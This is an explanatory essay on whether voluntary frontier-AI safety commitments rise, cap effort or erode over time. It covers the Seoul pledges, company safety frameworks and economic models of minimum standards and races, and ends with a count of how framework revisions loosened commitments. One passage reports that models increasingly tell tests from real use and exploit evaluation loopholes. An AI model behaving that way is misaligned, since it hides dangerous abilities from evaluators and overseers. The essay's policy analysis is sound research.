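# Do voluntary AI safety standards rise over time or become the limit of effort?

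## What a voluntary safety floor is and how it could move

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed with the British and South Korean governments on a common set of safety promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company would publish a policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and set thresholds beyond which it considered those risks intolerable. In the extreme case, according to the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which an outside panel grades AI companies twice a year, found that two years later four of the signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or voided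 their own pledges to pause.

It is less clear whether they broke the Seoul promise. Under the full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories' approaches "may evolve" if they explain the changes in public. They also committed to take account of emerging best practice. The agreement therefore left room for their approaches to become stricter or weaker. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the agreement and thought it would speed up the creation of shared standards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed it, but thought that regulation would have to follow.

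A voluntary safety floor is the minimum safety practice that a group of developers has agreed to meet, or that others expect of them. Over time, the floor could rise, sink, or become the most that any developer does.

### Frontier developers and their frameworks

A frontier developer builds AI models at or near the limit of what any existing model can do. The Seoul definition covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the category changes as the technology advances, and the same promise now applies to far more capable systems than it did at the signing.

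The main document to watch is the safety framework, a developer's published policy for testing its most capable models for catastrophic risk and acting on the results. (Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy, or scaling policy for short.) *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research organisation that proposed such policies in 2023, compares the twelve in existence. The floor is uneven even in which elements the frameworks include. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Only nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

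Most thresholds work in two steps, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey of practice among the large developers that belong to the Forum. The developer first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra safeguards. If so, the developer asks whether the risk that remains with safeguards is acceptable. The developer can answer this second question with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use.

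An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a model crosses a stated threshold. Such a promise is attractive because a company can make it before the danger exists and before having to pay for the safeguard.

Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is the best worked example. In version 2.2 of its scaling policy, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use these weapons. The company then had to apply a package of safeguards, "ASL-3", against both misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, says it switched on the package in May 2025, including classifiers that screen users' inputs and the model's outputs and block dangerous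 material. It had more trouble judging whether a model had reached the threshold than applying the safeguards. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results and could not show that the risk was high. In cases like this, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

A developer that makes a pause commitment goes further and promises to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the first version of Anthropic's policy, the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gives part of the reasoning, from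 an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Some developers address this worry with a competitor clause in their frameworks, which lets them relax or reconsider a safeguard in view of what rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on rivals, "Commitments Related to Competitors".

### The instruments, from 2023 to 2026

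Six instruments make up the floor as it stands, some of them joint promises, some company policies and some backed by law.

- The White House commitments, July and September 2023. Seven companies, and then eight more, promised the Biden administration to test products internally and externally before release, invest in cybersecurity, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) names all fifteen.
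- The Seoul commitments, May 2024. These brought in companies from Asia, Europe and the Middle East, and added risk thresholds and the duty to publish a framework.
- The company frameworks, from September 2023. Anthropic published first, and most of the others followed after Seoul. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Revision is frequent: Anthropic had reached version 3.3 by May 2026.
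- The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign, but the code gives them a way to meet legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess their framework at least once a year and send every update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, as Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, summarises the terms.
- California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. If they materially modify it, they have thirty days to publish the new text with a justification.
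- The White House accord, 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which provides for internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. It came with no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The quoted phrase is President Trump's, who also predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, reported on the day. The signatories left open a later turn to law, in a line that Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote from the document.

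Pre-emption is the displacement of lower-level law by higher-level law. It can take the form of a federal minimum, which would leave California free to require more, or a federal maximum, which would not. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to pre-empt state AI rules, so far without success.

### Four patterns and their signs

In the optimistic pattern, the safety floor works like a ratchet, rising in steps without falling back. Anthropic hoped its first scaling policy would start a "race to the top" of this kind, in which rivals copied the policy, the copies hardened into an industry standard, and the standard informed law. If a ratchet is at work, successive versions of the frameworks should add or tighten duties, and practices that began at one company should spread to the others. These gains should also survive once they become burdensome, which is a harder test to pass. Upward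 revisions made while the safeguards required little are weak evidence of a ratchet, because an if-then commitment requires almost nothing of a company until a model nears the threshold.

A voluntary safety floor acts as a ceiling when developers meet it and do no more. Companies would then cluster just above the minimum, and those that used to do more would gradually fall back towards it. Clustering alone is weak evidence of this, because it would also appear if companies that had been doing less improved to meet a new standard. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record of what each company did before the standard was introduced.

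Erosion is the weakening of the floor after developers have agreed to it. Its signs are later versions that narrow, soften or delete a duty, and deadlines that pass without consequence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded roughly that the voluntary system as a whole is eroding. At least part of what the four companies loosened when they retreated from their pause pledges belonged to the floor, because the Seoul commitments included a promise not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case. The rest may have gone beyond any common standard, in which case dropping it did not lower the floor.

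Dispersion, finally, means that some developers go well beyond the floor and the rest do not follow. It predicts a wide gap between the best developer and the median one, whereas a ceiling predicts a narrow gap. The grades that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026 suggest dispersion, but only weakly. On a scale that runs to 4.3, Anthropic came first of nine companies with 2.66, the median company scored 0.88 and the last scored 0.33. Two of the nine, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, were not among the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments. Without them the median rises to 1.32, still more than a full grade below Anthropic's score. However, the panel graded against absolute standards and not against the Seoul text, so the scores cannot show how far any company is above the agreed minimum. Some of the gap may come from signatories that have not yet reached the floor.

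These patterns can also occur together. The floor can erode while one company moves further ahead of the others, and testing standards can ratchet up while commitments to pause erode.

### Text, practice and what the models can do

Much disagreement about which pattern holds comes from people measuring different things. The strength of the text is the easiest to measure, because the documents are public. Zhu breaks each framework into commitments, statements in which a developer binds itself to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may", and looks for material changes between versions. A material change alters what a commitment requires, not just its wording. Zhu counts an edit as material if it changes at least one of six things: the scope, the threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, how much the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Dropping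 an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, while dropping one after "for example" is not. Developers usually also publish a revision account, their own statement of what changed between two versions, which may not match a line-by-line comparison.

Actual practice is harder to observe than written commitments because most of it happens inside the companies, and it can be weaker or stronger than the text suggests. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' conduct, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for safety practice. Practice can also improve while the text weakens. Anthropic kept working on its ASL-3 safeguards after May 2025, during the same period that it gave up its promise to pause, so tests of its classifiers might well show progress even though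 its scaling policy became weaker.

A floor can also be measured by its stringency relative to capability, meaning how much protection a given text or practice provides against what models can now do. This stringency can fall even if the wording stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a framework requires a filter that stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. At first, each answer that gets through gives an attacker a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Two years later, the model is more capable and the chance is 1 in 100. The company still complies fully, but the expected number of successes per 100 dangerous requests has risen from 0.0005 to 0.05. To keep the risk at its original level, the filter could let through only 5 requests in 10,000.

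A promise to test every model before deployment gives less assurance than it did in 2023, even if the company keeps it fully. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The models being tested can also do more. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and take long sequences of actions on their own, and the company's Mythos model was finding thousands of unknown software flaws and writing working exploits for them without human guidance.

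A developer can judge a model's risk against a fixed point in the past or by how much it adds to what is already available. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline when it asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum sees drawbacks to both approaches. A fixed baseline may put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards, while a moving one invites "risk creep", in which each release adds a little to a level of risk that earlier releases have already raised. A small edit can shift a framework from a fixed baseline towards a moving one. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI-accelerated research by comparison with "2020–2024 rates" of progress, but Zhu found that a later version refers only to "historical rates", without specifying the period.

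If-then commitments partly address this, because the same text requires developers to do more as their models cross more thresholds, but they work only up to the highest threshold defined. Anthropic defined its lower safety levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in later. The EU code requires signatories to define at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, which is meant to prevent such gaps. This keeps a threshold ahead of the model but does not guarantee that anyone can build the safeguard it requires. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that judged the level of security needed to protect model weights against the most capable states "currently not possible".

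## What economic theory predicts when a minimum is set

Economists have long studied minimum standards, mostly for products whose makers compete on quality. Much of their work concerns a firm that already exceeds a new minimum. The minimum doesn't require this firm to change, but it changes what rivals do, and the firm may then want to do more or less than before.

Suppose one developer, the laggard, would choose 2 units of safety effort. A more careful developer, the leader, chooses 7 units plus b times the laggard's effort, so b measures how much the leader's effort changes when the laggard's rises by one unit. A new minimum then raises the laggard's effort from 2 to 4 units.

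| Value of b | Leader before the floor | Leader after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Economists call the two firms' efforts strategic complements when b is positive and strategic substitutes when it is negative. The gap between them narrows in all three rows, so a narrowing gap alone is not enough to tell whether the leader's effort rose or fell. The unweighted average effort also rises in all three rows, but users may not be split equally between the firms. When b is −0.5, the laggard's effort rises by 2 units and the leader's falls by 1. If the leader serves more than two-thirds of all users, the average user ends up with less safety than before.

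If the floor is high enough, both developers do exactly what it requires, which makes it a ceiling in the strict sense. With b at −0.5, the leader's preferred effort falls as the floor rises, and is no higher than the floor once the floor reaches about 4.7. With b at 0, the floor must reach 7 for this to happen, and with b at 0.5 it must reach 14.

When b is positive, the leader's effort rises and falls with the laggard's. If the laggard cut its effort from 2 to 0, the leader in the first row would cut its own from 8 to 7.

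### Staying ahead of the minimum

The best-known argument for a positive b comes from *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991). In the model, two firms first choose the quality of their products and then compete on price. Better quality costs more to develop, but this cost does not depend on how many units the firm sells. The firms have a reason to choose different levels of quality, because if their products were nearly the same, customers would buy the cheaper one. A minimum forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which narrows the gap between the products and increases price competition. The higher-quality firm then raises its own quality, but it cannot fully restore the gap. Prices therefore fall relative to quality, more people buy, and every customer is better off. Ronnen thinks the case for a minimum is even stronger for safety products, which also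 benefit people who did not buy them.

Farzin and Akao (2013), in *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard*, point out that Ronnen's result requires a minimum only slightly above what the worse firm would have chosen, so that both firms stay in the market. They also note that the minimum raises the worse firm's profit and lowers the better firm's. The better firm would therefore have a reason to oppose the minimum, even though it makes that firm improve.

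Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, changed one assumption by having firms choose how much to sell and letting the market set the price, which makes competition between them milder. A slightly restrictive minimum now lowers total welfare (the firms' profits plus the customers' gains), because both firms lose profit and together they lose more than the customers gain. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, compares the two models and shows that the better firm raises its quality in both.

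The better firm's quality may change very little, though. *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2011) works through Valletti's model with numbers. A minimum that raises the worse firm's quality by 10%, from 0.09022 to 0.09924, raises the better firm's by about 0.15%, from 0.25194 to 0.25232, which gives a b of about 0.04. The paper also adds pollution that grows with the industry's output. If the pollution does enough harm, a binding minimum raises welfare, so the welfare result depends heavily on whether people outside the market are counted. The worst harms from AI would also fall largely on outsiders, so Valletti's result is a weak argument against a minimum safety standard.

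With a third firm, it is less certain whether the leader will raise or lower its quality. Pezzino describes a 1998 model by Scarpa in which three firms compete on price. When a minimum forces the worst firm to improve, the middle firm raises its quality to stay distinct from it, which brings it closer to the best firm. Price competition becomes so intense that the top position is no longer worth its cost, and the best firm cuts its quality. In Pezzino's own model, where three firms compete on quantity, the best firm raises its quality slightly and the middle firm lowers its quality slightly. There are more than three frontier developers, so it is hard to be confident about the sign of b based on two-firm models.

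Farzin and Akao get a clearly negative b by removing price competition, so an improvement by one firm earns less when the other firm's quality is higher. Their two firms have fixed market shares and differ only in how cheaply they can produce environmental quality. A very low minimum has no effect because both firms already exceed it. An intermediate minimum makes the high-cost firm raise its quality to meet it, while the low-cost firm lowers its quality to save money but stays above the minimum. Average quality can fall if the low-cost firm dominates the market and customers regard the two products as close substitutes.

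Which of these is the better guide to AI depends largely on how well customers can judge a system's safety and which kinds of safety they will pay for. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, doubt that customers can judge it well. They compare AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge for themselves, and add that neural networks are notoriously hard to explain. Customers could wait to see which systems fail, but this is a poor method if a failure could be catastrophic. Even well-informed customers may not pay for every kind of safety. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that does not leak its data, but much less reason to pay for one that will not help a stranger make a weapon.

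So b is more likely to be positive if outside testers publish detailed comparisons and large customers act on them. If customers learn only whether a developer meets the standard, b is probably negative. The leader's extra effort then earns it nothing, and it loses its earlier advantage of being the one company that could present itself as careful. Developers can also differentiate themselves in other ways, such as by having the most capable model, in which case the pressure Ronnen describes may have no effect on safety.

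### Doing enough to keep legislators away

Companies may also improve in order to avoid a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a kind of market entry, in which consumers might "enter" politics. Consumers will organise for a law only if they expect to gain enough to justify the effort and expense. Firms deter them by investing more than they otherwise would in making consumers better off, until a campaign is no longer worthwhile. In ordinary models of entry, by contrast, an established firm keeps a newcomer out by making the newcomer's prospects worse.

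In an invented example, a law would bring 10 units of safety, each worth 1 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 4. If companies already provide 6 units, the law would add only 4, so nobody has a reason to campaign. The companies stop at 6 because a seventh unit would cost them money and bring no further protection from the law. If campaigning cost only 2, the companies would provide 8 units. If it cost 7, then 3 units would be enough to prevent a campaign, and companies would have a reason to withdraw half of their promises if they still could.

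On this account, voluntary effort rises and falls with the threat of law. Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence that it rises, since firms released fewer toxic chemicals where membership of conservation groups, the study's measure of the threat, had increased. Using voluntary effort to head off regulation may work on others besides consumers. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek strict rules, especially when a whole industry joined.

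The effect of feared regulation on b depends on what legislators look at. If they care about the industry's total effort, the leader can cut one unit of effort for each unit the laggard adds, so b is negative. If they care about the worst company, extra effort by the leader does nothing to prevent regulation. The leader then has a reason to raise the laggard's effort but not its own, so b is close to zero. Fear of regulation makes b positive only under narrower conditions, for example if legislators treat a common minimum as proof that stricter rules are feasible and are more lenient toward companies that already exceed it.

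A leading company can also affect how strict the eventual law is, sometimes for the worse. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, start from a model like Ronnen's, in which a minimum raises both firms' quality, but let the better firm commit to a level of quality before the government sets the rule. The government then sets a weaker standard, and welfare falls. An early, binding promise by a careful company could therefore lower the minimum for everyone else, contrary to what advocates of a race to the top hope.

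### When today's effort becomes tomorrow's target

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, studied a problem familiar from economic planning. Planners commonly set next year's target partly by looking at this year's performance. An enterprise that does well earns a reward now but has to meet a harder target later, so it has a reason to hold back. (The name invites confusion. Weitzman's ratchet raises the target and for that reason discourages the effort.)

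Suppose an enterprise earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above its target, and each extra unit this year raises the target in every later year by half a unit. For each extra unit, the enterprise gains 1 now and loses 0.5 a year from then on, so the gain is gone after two years and the unit is a net loss after that. Only an enterprise that cares little about the future, or expects to be gone soon, would do its best.

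Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, start from the fact that a firm usually knows more than the planner about what it can do. Performing well reveals some of this knowledge. The same could happen in AI. A developer that delays a release by three months for extra testing shows that it can survive the delay, and others may come to expect it because the Seoul signatories promised to take account of emerging best practice. A cautious developer might keep quiet about its best safeguards, or describe them as experiments, so that nobody can hold it to them.

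The ratchet effect may be weaker among AI developers than in a planned economy. A new target would also bind the leader's rivals, and might cost them more. Farzin and Akao mention models by Salop and Scheffman in which a dominant firm profits from stricter product standards because they raise its smaller competitors' costs. A leader in that position would want its own practice to become the rule. Competition may also weaken the effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found that it nearly disappeared in a labour market when they introduced competition, though AI developers have less choice over who sets their targets than workers have over their employers.

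### Races and the cost of delay

Safety takes time as well as money, and in a race a rival may use that time to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

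If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety makes a team more likely to win, which is worth more when enmity is higher. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety equals μ divided by the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams, capped at 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety.

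If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower would have to drop to 0.3 to catch up. Winning at that level is worth 0.3 to the follower. Losing is worth the same, since the leader succeeds with a probability of 0.6 and the follower values that success at 0.5. The follower gains nothing by catching up, so the leader can stay at 0.6. In general, the leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At the full enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3.

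Armstrong and colleagues do not include a minimum standard in their model, but one is easy to add. Suppose that neither team can go below a safety level of 0.2. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can now choose a safety level of up to 0.5 without being overtaken, because the follower can no longer drop to zero. The leader's safety rises one for one with the floor, so b is 1. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader had already chosen 0.6 without the floor, so the floor does not change its choice and b is 0. A floor therefore raises the leader's safety most when the race is most hostile. But it works only if both teams keep to it, and a hostile race is also where a laggard has most reason to break a voluntary promise.

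Delay can also make b negative if the floor slows the leader more than the laggard. This could happen if a standard requires long tests of only the most capable models, or if the leader moves its best safety researchers from new work to compliance.

The race model makes the strong assumptions that there is one race, one winner and one moment of danger. Askell and colleagues think that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and they acknowledge that being first may not be much of an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research. They also argue that drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of failure. The race model is therefore best read as an account of what happens when these outside pressures are weak.

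### When a competitor clause holds cooperation together

Askell and colleagues treat careful development as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if everyone were careful, but each has a reason to cut corners. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose two companies each get 4 if both are careful and 1 if both cut corners. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each company then does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. If liability law reduces the payoff for cutting corners alone from 5 to 3, a company does better by being careful when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. If a company that is careful alone also gets 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold falls to one third.

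A competitor clause, which lets a company drop an expensive safeguard once its rival has dropped its own, can bring about this last improvement. The clause reduces what the company loses by committing first, so a company that might otherwise promise nothing needs less trust in its rival to commit.

The clause can also deter the rival. If the companies face the original payoffs every year, each gets 4 a year when both stay careful. A company that cuts corners gets 5 in the first year, but if its rival then does the same, it gets 1 in every year that follows. Staying careful is worthwhile as long as a company values each year's payoff at least a quarter as much as the previous year's. If the rival takes two years to notice, that threshold rises to a half. Conditional promises therefore work better when companies can quickly see what the others do and expect to compete for a long time. Askell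 and colleagues warn that very fast AI progress would make the situation more like a single round, where the threat of a later response has little effect.

The clause's effect depends heavily on what triggers it. A clause triggered by a rival's conduct, such as releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, gives the rival a reason to behave well. One triggered by the rival's capability does not, because it may release a company from its promise even when the rival is careful and merely fast. OpenAI made the opposite kind of promise in 2018, when it said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This made a rival's lead a reason to cooperate more, which in the race model is a promise to lower enmity.

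The distinction between capability and conduct also helps reconcile two views of transparency. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about teams' capabilities makes races more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, the probability of a disaster is one half if nobody knows any team's capability and two-thirds if everybody knows them all. Askell and colleagues think that openness about a company's intentions and actions builds trust. A developer therefore helps its rivals to cooperate by publishing its safeguards, but may only make them hurry if it publishes how close it is to the next breakthrough.

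A clause is dangerous when a single defector can release every company from its promise. Suppose six companies have each promised to keep a safeguard unless another drops it, and each has an independent 10% chance of dropping it for its own reasons. The probability that at least one does so is 47%. The other promises may then lapse, because each company that drops the safeguard gives the rest another rival to cite. If the clause required two defectors, the probability of triggering it would be 11%. The risk is greater still if the clause covers any developer in the world, including those that never joined the agreement, because the least careful developer could then set the effective minimum for all of them.

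Who decides that a rival has defected is just as important. Askell and colleagues note that when an agreement is unclear, there is no sharp distinction between keeping it and breaking it. A company that wants to drop a safeguard and can judge its rivals' behaviour for itself will tend to conclude that they have defected. Honest mistakes can also start a spiral in which each company relaxes its safeguards because the other has. Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness, meaning that a company does not respond immediately to every apparent breach. A clause can build this in by requiring outside confirmation of a breach, letting the company relax only the safeguard its rival dropped, and requiring it to restore that safeguard when the rival does.

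Even a well-designed clause is useful only as long as no developer carries out the threat in it. AI developers punish one another by dropping safeguards, which puts the public at risk, whereas companies that punish one another in a price war lower prices for their customers.

### Which pattern to expect

Dispersion is the easiest outcome to explain, because companies will offer different levels of quality if customers want them. In Pezzino's model of three identical firms with no minimum, the best firm chooses nearly ten times the quality of the worst and nearly three times that of the middle firm. A minimum far below the leader's level leaves most of such a gap in place, particularly if b is close to zero.

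A ratchet requires much more, because the leader has to raise its effort when the floor rises, and someone then has to raise the floor again. Even then, effort may stop rising. In the earlier example with b at 0.5, a standard-setter might reset the floor every year to half of the leader's effort. The floor and the leader's effort would start at 4 and 9, rise to 4.5 and 9.25 the next year, and then level off near 4.67 and 9.33. For effort to keep pace with more capable models, something such as stricter liability, better-informed customers or a frightening accident would have to raise the 7 units that the leader chooses regardless of the laggard. The leader must also not foresee these resets too well, or it will hold back for the reasons Weitzman gives.

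Theory predicts that a minimum standard becomes the limit of effort when companies gain nothing by exceeding it. This happens when customers can see only whether a company has passed, or when companies are careful mainly to avoid legislation and have already done enough to avoid it. The minimum is also likely to become the limit if b is negative and the minimum is high. This outcome is not necessarily bad, since a high minimum that every company meets may protect the public better than one excellent company among several careless ones.

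The minimum is likely to erode when the pressure that produced it weakens. The threat of legislation may recede, or the leader's margin may become too small to absorb the delay. Erosion is even more likely if many companies have made their promises conditional on one another and no independent party decides when the conditions have failed. A strongly positive b makes this worse, because a leader that would raise its standards in response to its rivals will also lower them when its rivals do.

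## Line-by-line comparison of framework versions

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether the frameworks are getting stricter or weaker by tracking individual promises from one version to the next. When developers changed the substance of an existing promise, they loosened it about three-quarters of the time. This is the most systematic evidence so far on how the texts have changed, but it is easy to overinterpret.

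### Following a promise from one version to the next

Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit. The collection includes 43 versions, counting nine files that developers replaced without changing the version label. Only seven of the twelve have published more than one labelled version. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have not, so the study cannot show whether their frameworks have become stricter or weaker.

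The seven developers' frameworks form 19 pairs of consecutive versions, of which Zhu traced twelve. For each commitment in the earlier version, the task was to find the passage in the later version that dealt with the same subject. Each commitment then received one of six codes:

- Retained, if nothing material changed.
- Strengthened, if the developer now has to do more, or do it in more cases.
- Weakened, if the developer now has to do less.
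- Removed, if the later version has no counterpart.
- Relocated, if the commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.
- Added, if it appears only in the later version.

The twelve pairs gave 710 coded commitments. The strength of an obligation is one of six things that can make a change material, and Zhu ranked it on four levels. The strongest level covers "must", "will" and plain statements of what the company does, followed by "intend" or "aim", then "may" or "consider", and finally "recommend". If a change strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu coded it as weakened.

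A Google DeepMind promise illustrates the procedure. Version 2.0 of the company's framework said that after a model's deployment the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". (Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.) Version 3.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The change from "will" to "may" is a drop from the top rung to the third, and an update now depends on the company finding it necessary. The change is therefore material, and Zhu codes the commitment as weakened. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), removes "if deemed necessary" but keeps "may", so it does not restore the original promise.

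Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also considered this edit a weakening and marked Google DeepMind down for it. Their assessment is only partly independent support, because Zhu set the coding standard using examples from their comparison, including this one.

### Which way the changes went

Developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments across the twelve pairs. In 230 of these (75%), they weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The table counts all three as loosened. Its last column gives the share of material changes, including additions, that readers could not fully identify from the developer's account of the revision.

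| Revision | Commitments in earlier version | Materially changed | Loosened | Added | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 57 | 47 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 60 | 56 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 41 | 32 | 30 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 23 | 17 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 16 | 6 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 24 | 11 | 57 | 67% |
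| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 40 | 13 | 9 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no account |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 42 | 27 | 17 | 7 | no account |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 43 | 4 | 1 | 5 | no account |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 34 | 24 | 10 | no account |

The earlier versions contained 536 commitments in total. At the next traced revision, developers loosened about 43% of these, tightened about 14% and left the rest materially unchanged. Regardless of what developers added elsewhere, this pattern is inconsistent with a strict ratchet, in which existing commitments never loosen.

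The share of changed commitments that were loosened varied widely between revisions. OpenAI's 2025 revision loosened 30 of the 32 commitments it changed, and Anthropic's version 3.0 loosened 56 of 60. Meta's 2026 revision was nearly even, loosening 11 of 24, while Google DeepMind's version 3.1 loosened only 6 of 16. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, also found a stronger security standard in that version, particularly against insiders. Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 loosened commitments, but even without Anthropic, 67% of changed commitments were loosened. Leaving out any other single developer gives a share between 73% and 78%.

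One small change at Microsoft is a good example of a minimum becoming the limit of effort. The company used to promise a discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve. It now promises one at least every twelve months, and explains in its change log that this aligns the schedule "with regulatory obligations". The EU code of practice requires only a yearly assessment, and Microsoft reduced its more frequent commitment to match, though one promise about meetings is weak evidence about the industry.

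Seven of the 19 pairs are missing from these figures, and including them could move the total in either direction. Five are Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu traced one of those, from version 3.0 to 3.1, as a separate check and found four weakened commitments and one addition. Another missing pair is Google DeepMind's revision from version 1.0 to 2.0. Google DeepMind (2025) says it adopted "a more rigorous safety mitigation process" in that revision, including a safety case. The study therefore counts the later loosening of the safety-case promise but not the revision that the company presented as tightening the process.

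### What readers could learn from the developers' accounts

Zhu also asked whether someone who read only a developer's revision account would know what had changed. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. It comes in two forms because many accounts mention a change only vaguely. If M is the number of material changes, S the number the account omits altogether and P the number it identifies only in part, then:

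- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

Microsoft's new schedule falls under P. The company wrote in the change log that it was "adjusting" the schedule, but readers could not tell whether reviews would become more or less frequent.

Eight of the twelve pairs had a revision account, and these eight contained 392 material changes, including additions. The accounts clearly identified 140 of the changes, partly identified 134 and omitted 118. The lenient rate, which counts only the omitted changes, is 30%, and adding the partly identified ones gives a strict rate of 64%.

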